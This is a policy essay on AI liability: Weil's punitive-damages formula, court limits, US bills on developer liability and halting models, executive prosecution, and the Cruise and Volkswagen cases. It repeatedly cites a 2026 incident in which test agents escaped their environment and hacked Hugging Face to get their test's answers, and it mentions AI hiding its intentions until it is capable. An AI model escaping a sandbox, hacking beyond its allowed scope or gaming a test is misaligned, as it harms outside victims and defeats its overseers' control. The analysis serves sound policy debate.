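These bills make developers liable for more than they would be if the law treated AI agents as employees. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who breaks a customer's arm while working the door, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. By the same reasoning, a developer would be liable for an agent that hacked a company to complete its assigned task, but probably not for one that pursued a goal of its own. Such an agent could be far more dangerous, and the developer should still be liable for it.

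### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

Strict liability does not help when a disaster costs more than the developer can pay. Weil therefore wants courts to charge developers for the risk of such disasters before they happen. After a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the developer would pay for the harm it caused, plus punitive damages for the larger risk it took.

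His formula appears in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff. N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for, CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total loss the developer should expect to cause in cases small enough to pay for. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the larger danger.

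Suppose an AI system causes $50 million of harm, and releasing it carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe, N, is $1 billion. The table shows how the award changes with the number of similar accidents the developer should have expected. It leaves out the last fraction for now.

| Accidents expected, at $50 million each | Total expected loss (CT) | Punitive damages for each accident | Punitive damages compared with the loss |
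|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1 billion | $50 million | Equal |
| 5 | $250 million | $200 million | 4 times |
| 1 | $50 million | $1 billion | 20 times |
| A 1 in 10 chance of one | $5 million | $10 billion | 200 times |

In every row, the developer pays $1 billion in punitive damages on average, which equals the risk it imposed on everyone else. Weil suggests that courts could estimate CT by adding up the harm that the system actually did, but this would fail in the last row. The court would see one accident and award $1 billion. Since the accident had only a 1 in 10 chance of happening, the developer would pay $100 million on average.

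The last fraction, EP/EA, compares how much preventing different injuries would reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve an injury also halve that risk, E is 1. If they reduce the risk by only 10%, E is 0.2. Suppose a system does $50 million of harm by deceiving the people supervising it, with an E of 1, and another $50 million by making mistakes in tax returns, with an E of 0.2. The average E is 0.6, so the victims of the deception would receive about $833 million of the $1 billion and the taxpayers about $167 million. This should discourage a developer from fixing its tax software while ignoring the deception.

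Weil's rule could change the decision of the hypothetical developer with $40 billion in assets. The developer refused to spend $500 million to cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1%, because it could never pay for most of the damage. If a smaller accident were certain to happen first, the precaution would reduce the developer's punitive damages from $2 billion to $1 billion, so it would be worth buying. A $100 billion disaster would probably count as uninsurable, since Weil said in 2024 that insurance policies tended to cover at most about $10 billion.

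### Whether courts could award that much

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces 100 people into joining a clinical trial. Each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which makes the expected loss $2 billion. Split equally among the participants, each would receive $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times the harm they suffered.

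The US Supreme Court would probably not allow this. It held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the ordinary damages will rarely satisfy the constitutional right to due process. If punitive damages were nine times the harm, the trial's participants would share $90 million, only 4.5% of the expected loss. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the case. Weil's proposal would charge a developer for risks to millions of such people.

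In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), however, the Court upheld punitive damages of $10 million for a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused a much larger loss. In 2007, the Court limited this reasoning to harm that the plaintiff might have suffered.

Courts also generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, so ordinary carelessness isn't enough. Weil admits that judges have not adopted even the simpler rule proposed by Polinsky and Shavell, who are much more prestigious scholars than he is. He thinks legislation is more likely to succeed. A state could remove the recklessness requirement for AI and warn developers in advance what they might owe. The warning would answer part of the due process objection, but the limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages might still apply.

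It may also seem unfair for someone to receive $20 million for a $100,000 injury. Deterrence only requires that the developer pay, so the state could take a share. Oregon has directed 60% of punitive awards to a fund for crime victims. However, taking most of the money would weaken victims' incentive to sue. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for computing power instead of suing, but it might have sued if it could have won $1 billion.

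### Putting a number on the risk

A jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil suggests testing the model for each way it might cause one. Experts would estimate the chance that the model was capable of causing the catastrophe that way and the chance that it would do so if it could. If each was 1%, the combined chance would be 1 in 10,000, as in the example above. The jury would judge the risk from what the developer knew or should have known at the time.

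Small differences in these estimates could greatly change the award. Suppose a court decided that the attack on Hugging Face had carried some chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe and charged OpenAI the full expected loss. If the chance was 1 in a million, the company would owe $10 million, or about 75 minutes of its reported revenue. At 1 in 10,000, it would owe $1 billion, or about five days of revenue, and at 1 in 100, $100 billion, or about 17 months of revenue. Weil accepts that the risk may have been small, because the agents seemed to be seeking only the answers to their test. But he argues that once they had escaped, only this narrow goal prevented something worse.

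He answers the objection that nobody can estimate such risks by arguing that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is true, but a jury would have to name a sum of money, while a regulator can refuse to approve a model because it seems too dangerous.

Weil also argues that juries only need to be right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. This doesn't work if some awards are too large to collect. Suppose the right award is $10 billion, but one jury in ten awards $100 billion and the others award nothing. The average award is correct, but a developer with $40 billion in assets would pay only $4 billion on average. Rhee notes in *A financial economic theory of punitive damages* that the Supreme Court saw rare, extreme awards as the main problem in *Exxon v. Baker* (2008). The Court there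 cut the punitive damages for the Exxon Valdez spill from $2.5 billion to about $500 million, the same amount as the ordinary damages.

Trout doubts that such an "oblique and noisy signal" would make developers more careful, and suggests they might get more for their money by hiring good lawyers. The Facebook penalties support his view, since New Mexico won 54 times as much as six other states combined. The training fee Trout proposes would be much more predictable, but his experts would have to estimate the same risks before anything had gone wrong.

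Legislators could make awards more predictable by writing a formula into law. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed multiplying damages according to how many warning signs from a list the accident matched. Weil finds this formula arbitrary, and thinks it would still leave juries a lot of discretion because a system might only partly match a warning sign. He would accept a fixed formula if someone found a good enough one.

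### If no smaller accident comes first

Weil's proposal deters developers only if they expect a smaller accident before a catastrophe. He concedes that some dangers might not cause a smaller accident first. For example, an AI system might hide its intentions until it was capable enough to succeed, or the first pathogen that terrorists made with a chatbot's help might start a pandemic.

Larger punitive awards can make up for the rarity of accidents only up to a point. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50 million accident before the catastrophe in the table, the punitive award would have to be $1 trillion. That is most of OpenAI's reported valuation, and no insurer would cover it.

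Lawsuits may also be too slow. New Mexico's judgment against Meta came more than eight years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Weil answers that the expectation of paying deters developers, and that legislators can create it by passing a law before any accident. He would also require insurance, so that developers paid something before anything went wrong.

The proposal on Oxford Law Blogs would make developers share the damages that one of them cannot pay, and it does not depend on a smaller accident. Each company's share would be based on its risk, as estimated from measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. But these measures have the same flaw as the old nuclear fee, because a developer could not lower its share by being more careful with the same model.

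### The bills on offer

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published a model bill for legislators to adopt, summarised in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). Under the bill, a frontier developer would be strictly liable if its AI model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The harm could come from one event or build up over a year. Victims could sue as a group, and a developer could not use the fact that the model had acted on its own as a defence. If several developers had worked on the model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them.

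The bill would also void contracts that make other companies cover a frontier developer's liability. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms can't stop an outsider from suing the provider, but they may help the provider recover any damages it pays from a customer who had no way to fix the model.

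The model bill solves a different problem from Weil's proposal. It would make liability for a catastrophe much easier to prove, but would not apply to near misses such as the Hugging Face attack. It also would not make the developer with $40 billion buy the $500 million precaution, because the precaution would still save it only $400 million in expected damages. The bill could strongly deter disasters that cost more than $1 billion but less than the developer could pay, which is a wide range for OpenAI or Google.

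On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers and is meant to clarify who is liable when AI agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). This could help victims such as Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test. An earlier draft that Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte was closer to the state AI laws. It relied on safety plans, incident reports, audits, civil penalties and injunctions, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks on the same day as the CLAIM Act draft, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026).

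The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI nationwide. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that people who sue over a bad design would still have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill from March 2026 would drop this requirement for designs that are "manifestly unreasonable", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

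Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would make a developer liable if it had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards. OpenAI could not have denied knowing in July that its agents could hack, since it was testing that ability.

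| Proposal | What a victim would have to show | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | The model caused the harm | After a catastrophe |
| Rhode Island and New York bills | The AI's conduct would be wrongful for a human, and no user or intermediary was at fault | After any such harm |
| AI LEAD Act | A defect, inadequate warning or broken promise | After harm from an AI product |
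| AI Agent Accountability Act | The developer lacked reasonable safeguards | After hacking by an agent |
| Weil's punitive damages | The harm and the size of the larger risk | After a near miss that did some harm |

Of the proposals in the table, only Weil's would charge a developer for a disaster too large to pay for.

### Innovation, China and open models

Opponents of wider liability argue it would slow useful work. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting developers, unless they were reckless, from some lawsuits over AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Her office said current rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk" even when trained people use the tools, according to NBC News. Her argument is reasonable for a diagnostic tool whose advice a doctor checks, but much less so for an agent that acts without supervision.

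Full liability might also stop projects that benefit society much more than they benefit their developers. Weil proposes that the government subsidise such projects instead of letting developers impose risks on strangers. This is sensible in principle, but Congress would have to identify which projects deserve a subsidy and how much each should get. A developer facing large damages could not count on receiving a subsidy.

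MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes Hawley as an exception among Republicans, many of whom stress the need to compete with China. The strength of this objection depends on the risk. An expected bill of $1 billion would be about 1.4% of OpenAI's reported annual revenue, which would hardly threaten the United States' lead. An expected bill of $100 billion could stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but in the earlier example that would mean a 1 in 100 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Stopping would then be the right decision, unless a Chinese company would take the same risk anyway.

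Weil accepts that American liability law can't solve this problem alone. A US court could order a Chinese developer to pay damages, but the victims might not be able to collect them. A treaty that let courts in each country enforce the other's judgments would help, though he doubts one is feasible.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, make liability harder to apply. Their developers can't recall them or monitor how people use them. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make a developer liable for foreseeable catastrophes caused by modified versions of its model for five years after release. Some American developers would probably stop publishing their strongest models. Researchers and small companies that depend on those models might switch to Chinese ones, whose makers would be harder to sue.

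Liability also can't cover every harm that follows from publishing a model. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists used a modified version of a Meta model to build a bioweapon. But if the model helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI then rushed out a dangerous system to stay ahead, no court would make Meta pay for the resulting harm. He therefore thinks open-weight models may need some direct regulation.

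## Punishing executives and halting AI systems

Weil's punitive damages, like any fine, lose their effect once a company has no money left to pay them. Courts can also imprison the people who made the decisions, and governments can order the company to halt its AI systems. Neither of these sanctions depends on the company's wealth.

### Who bears a fine

A fine on a company falls on its shareholders. Most of them had no say in the offence, and some bought their shares after it. The managers who took the risk lose money only through their own shares and bonuses. A manager who owns 0.01% of the company bears $200,000 of a $2 billion fine. A precaution that makes the disaster one percentage point less likely saves her an expected $2,000. Missing a release date to take that precaution could easily cost her more.

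Admati and colleagues argue that fining a manager personally may not help much, because the company can make up for the fine through her pay. Companies also buy insurance for their directors and officers. But a prison sentence can't be shifted to an employer or an insurer.

American law already lets courts convict some executives without proof that they knew about an offence. John Park, the defendant in *United States v. Park* (1975), was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors had found rats in one of its warehouses and later in another. Park said he had delegated the problem to people he trusted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. An executive can escape conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

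This "responsible officer" doctrine came from the 1938 drug law that followed the elixir deaths. Its penalties are usually light. Park paid $250. In 2015 a judge sentenced two egg company executives to three months in prison each over a salmonella outbreak that sickened at least 1,900 people, although neither admitted knowing the eggs were contaminated. The doctrine mostly covers food, drugs and similar threats to public welfare, so Congress would probably have to extend it to AI.

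### Naming the responsible manager in advance

Britain took another approach after the financial crisis of 2008. Under its Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, regulators must approve people before they take the most senior jobs. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament first planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped this requirement before it took effect.

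The penalties have been few and modest. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for failing to supervise a supplier properly before a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. TSB had paid £48.65 million. A separate criminal offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison, covers reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail, but nobody has gone to prison for it.

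In a 2020 evaluation by Britain's banking regulator, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the regulator was assessing its own policy and the firms had reason to sound cooperative. Banks also faced many other new rules in those years. In 2025 the government proposed loosening the regime to reduce its cost.

The statements of responsibilities would still be useful for AI. If OpenAI had named one executive as responsible for monitoring agents during tests, that person would have had a stronger reason to insist on the monitoring the company's researchers considered important. Investigators would also have known whom to question first.

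### Prison at Volkswagen

Volkswagen is the best-known recent case in which managers at a large company went to prison. It sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions by testing cars on roads, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

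The diesel emissions scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. An American court sentenced an engineer, James Liang, to 40 months in prison and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years. In May 2025 a German court sentenced two more former managers to prison, one for four and a half years. But the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, who denies wrongdoing, has not faced a verdict. American prosecutors charged him in 2018, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States, and his German trial stopped because of his health. Volkswagen recovered about €288 million in a 2021 settlement, including €270 million from insurers and €11.2 million from Winterkorn.

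Prosecutors had two advantages at Volkswagen that they may lack after an AI disaster. Employees had designed the software to cheat, and internal messages showed that they knew its purpose. If an AI company secretly tuned a model to pass a safety test, prosecutors could similarly charge its managers with fraud under existing law. A company that lost control of a model through carelessness would be much harder to prosecute. The threat of prison also existed throughout the years when Volkswagen cheated, but it did little to deter people who didn't expect to get caught.

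### Charging AI companies and their executives

Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would extend the federal law against hacking to AI agents. According to MeriTalk, a company or person would be liable for knowingly operating an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. Developers would face criminal as well as civil liability if they had reason to know their agents could hack but didn't have reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to block such conduct. Courts would probably have to decide which safeguards were reasonable.

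Murphy says the bill would force the heads of AI companies "to develop responsibly or face prison time". But the developer is usually a company, which cannot go to prison. To imprison an executive, prosecutors would probably have to connect that person to the missing safeguards, unless the bill adopts something like the rule in *Park*.

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a new offence with which companies themselves could be charged. In criminal law, the rule that makes companies answer for their employees does not cover AI agents, and an agent has no guilty mind. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would treat the agent's conduct as the company's own. Slabe objects that this would ignore the quality of the company's safeguards, and that prosecutors would still have to fit an AI system's behaviour to a crime written for people.

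Slabe's alternative borrows from a British law that makes a large organisation guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. Under his version, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

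This puts the burden of proof on the party that holds the evidence, which would have helped against Boeing or OpenAI. But a harm threshold low enough to include the attack on Hugging Face would also catch many ordinary software failures, while a high one would leave out most near misses. British banks persuaded Parliament to drop a similar burden on their managers, and AI companies would surely lobby against this one.

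A court could also place a convicted company on probation and order it to build a compliance programme under supervision. Slabe sees this, along with the power to order a model withdrawn, as a major advantage over damages. PG&E's probation gives reason for caution, because it ended while the judge still considered the company a menace. Probation for an AI company would need a supervisor who understood the technology and a way to extend supervision if the company remained dangerous.

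Florida has named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a lawsuit. The suit is civil, so it cannot send him to prison. Officers are generally liable for wrongful acts that they personally direct or take part in, so Altman's position alone should not make him liable. OpenAI or an insurer might pay any damages for him. The suit could still matter if it made him explain his decisions under oath. The FTC's critics complained that Zuckerberg never had to do this before the agency settled with Facebook.

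### Objections to personal liability

In a large company, many people contribute to a bad decision without any of them committing a crime. Prosecutors therefore tend to charge whoever was closest to the accident, as they did with Boeing's technical pilot and BP's rig supervisors, and juries may sympathise with a scapegoat. AI makes it even harder to show what anyone knew. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told senators that agents work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail. He also described companies relying on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). If a monitor misses an attack, perhaps no human knew about it at the time.

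Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the same hearing that criminal law has a place but that having to prove intent could limit hacking laws. He encouraged Congress to make developers strictly liable instead, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Strict liability would help victims win damages, but few people would accept long prison sentences for executives who had not been careless. Slabe notes that the Supreme Court has mostly confined strict criminal liability to offences with modest penalties.

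Criminal liability might also discourage companies from looking for danger. If knowing that an agent can hack makes its developer liable, the developer has a reason to test less, and its staff have a reason not to write down their worries. The "reason to know" standard in Hawley and Murphy's bill reduces this problem, because after the summer of 2026 no frontier developer can plausibly deny having reason to suspect that its agents could hack. The standard does less to encourage honest reports after an accident.

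One solution is to punish concealment more heavily than the accident. Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, received three years' probation in 2023 for hiding from the FTC a hack of data on 57 million users. Prosecutors had to prove only that he covered up the hack, not that he could have prevented it. A similar rule for AI would give executives a personal reason to report incidents, which the $1 million fines in the state laws do not. It would not stop them from monitoring so little that they had nothing to report.

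### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a driverless taxi company that General Motors controlled, lost far more from a suspension than from fines. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misjudged the collision, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

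Cruise's first accounts emphasised the human driver and left out the dragging. When Cruise met officials the next day, it tried to show them a video of the whole incident, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video. Its staff did not mention the dragging aloud, according to a law firm Cruise later hired to investigate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide.

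In 2024, California's utility regulator fined Cruise $112,500, the federal road safety regulator fined it $1.5 million, and federal prosecutors fined it $500,000 after it admitted filing a false report. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, equal to six and a half minutes of General Motors' 2023 revenue. Cruise's chief executive resigned within weeks of the suspension, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding its driverless taxis after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. Cruise had not regained its driverless permits in California by then.

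The suspension was one of several causes. Cruise was losing billions of dollars a year before the collision, and General Motors said the business would take too much time and money to expand in an increasingly competitive market. In August 2023, regulators had also asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after a crash with a fire engine. The suspension made each of these problems worse. Cruise could not earn driverless fares in its main market, while its rival Waymo kept operating and provided more than 150,000 paid trips a week by late 2024.

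Cruise was easy to halt because it needed a permit, and passengers could take another taxi. Unusually, hiding the accident probably hurt the company more than the accident alone would have. If Cruise had described the dragging at once, it might have faced a recall and a shorter suspension. AI developers do not need a permit to train or release a model in the United States, so a government would need some other power to halt them.

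### The proposed powers to halt a model

Members of Congress and Anthropic have proposed four such powers. The table compares them.

| Proposal | What would allow a halt | Who would decide | Maximum penalty for disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident outside testing, such as 10 deaths, $100 million of damage or a loss of control | Secretary of Homeland Security | $20 million a day |
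| FRONTIER Act | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Secretary of Commerce | $10 million a day, and 10 years in prison if wilful |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | A judgement that a model is unsafe to release | The government, with details unsettled | Not public |
| Anthropic's draft | The same size of risk, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Not public |

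The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $2 million a day for failing to do so. After an incident, the Secretary could order anything from cutting off one user to a complete shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Regulators would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether users could move to a backup or an earlier version of the model. This would reduce the danger of switching off a system that hospitals or banks rely on.

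The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce act before any harm occurred, and would cover training and internal use as well as release. A provisional order could take effect immediately and last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary would have to make the finding again to renew the order.

The Act would also require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. California's law leaves the safety standard to the developer, whereas the Act would set one, though it may be weak. A model that brought the world 1% of the $15 quadrillion that Russell attributes to artificial general intelligence would have benefits worth $150 trillion. It could pass the test even with a one in ten chance of causing a $16 trillion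 pandemic, because the expected loss from the pandemic would be $1.6 trillion.

The Senate draft comes from Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let companies challenge a blocked release in court. In September the senators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

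Anthropic's draft restricts the government the most. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge in Washington, D.C., before a model could be halted, and no other agency could suspend one, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic would benefit from a higher bar for halting its products, although it deserves some credit for proposing a binding law at all.

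The daily penalties could be too small to make a company obey. OpenAI's reported revenue is about $192 million a day, so a $20 million penalty is roughly a tenth of its daily revenue. If an order stopped a model that earned more than $20 million a day, a company concerned only with money would keep it running and pay the penalty. Under both House bills, the government could also go to court to enforce the order. The FRONTIER Act adds prison for anyone who wilfully violates an order or directs someone else to do so, and an executive could not treat prison as a business expense. A wilful violation would also be easier to prove than carelessness, because the executive would have received a written order.

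### Whether these powers would have covered the July break-in

None of the four proposals would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, because OpenAI did not know about it and so would not have known to shut the system down. The proposals could only have affected what OpenAI did afterward.

The Kill Switch Act might not have applied even then. It covers systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began in a test, and OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The government could reply that the Act defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. OpenAI had also released the other model. Still, the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI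 disclosed the break-in, so it would be odd to leave this question to a court. Limiting the exclusion to tests that stay inside their environment would settle it.

The FRONTIER Act fits better because it covers internal use. It also requires developers to report any loss of control, even if no one gets hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in. It is less certain that the Secretary could have halted further tests, because that would have required finding that the tests presented an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The agents had carried out a cyberattack without supervision, but they caused nothing close to that much harm.

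Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would first have had to accept a similar argument. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far has met the draft's thresholds. A judge could still issue an order, because the thresholds concern what might happen next, but the company's lawyers would have a strong argument against it. The Senate draft's power covers releases, so it probably would not have applied to an internal test, though the draft's duty of care might have.

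### How a government could misuse the power

The government has already halted frontier models without any of these laws. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales to foreign countries, to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5. The halt covered two models and lasted from 12 June to 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The Trump administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon that February. The department may have had good reason to worry about the models' hacking abilities, but a company in a dispute with the government could reasonably suspect other motives.

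The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent such misuse. The Secretary would have to notify Congress of an order within three days, publish final orders, and justify a provisional order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. The Act would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Using export controls for that purpose would become illegal.

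This protects companies from improvised orders, but it also makes the public's safety depend on one official. A Secretary who favoured a company, or feared slowing the industry, could do nothing, and no other federal agency could step in. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick influenced his decisions on chip exports. Requiring a judge's approval, as Anthropic proposes, would guard against a Secretary who acts too readily, but not against one who fails to act. Letting more than one agency ask the judge for an order would reduce both risks.

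### What would happen to state laws

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws.

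Supporters argue that one national standard is easier to follow than differing state laws. The federal fines would also be higher, at up to $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general could opt in to enforcing them. California's case against OpenAI relies on general laws that do not single out AI developers, and the Act preserves those laws.

Opponents of overriding state AI laws fear that Congress would replace those laws with something weaker and then fail to update it. States acted while Congress did not, and a state can correct a mistake without waiting for Washington. The opposition includes Republicans such as Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who called overriding the states "a subsidy to Big Tech" (Duffy, 2025, *Trump renews effort to block states from regulating AI*). In July 2025 the Senate voted almost unanimously to strip a larger bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing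 state AI laws.

A compromise would make federal law a minimum that states could exceed. Trahan published an outline of such a version on 19 November, and Ted Lieu, the Democrat who introduced the Kill Switch Act, also opposes a federal ceiling. The compromise would give up most of the uniformity that the industry wants, so the bill may lose Republican support. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may advance her new version without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte.

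### Prospects in Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lieu wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before then, but the bill is still in committee. If he fails, joining the House Democratic leadership in January should help him get a vote.

President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, and he can veto whatever Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes to get through the Senate in the first place, which would take at least four Republicans. Hawley is a likely supporter of tougher rules, but he is an exception in his party.

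Public opinion may help, but it is unclear which bills voters favour. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, though many of them may care more about electricity prices than about rogue agents.

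Some Democrats want to go well beyond an emergency power, though neither of their two bills is likely to survive a veto. According to Crowell & Moring, a planned bill by Representative Ro Khanna would impose criminal penalties on AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public.
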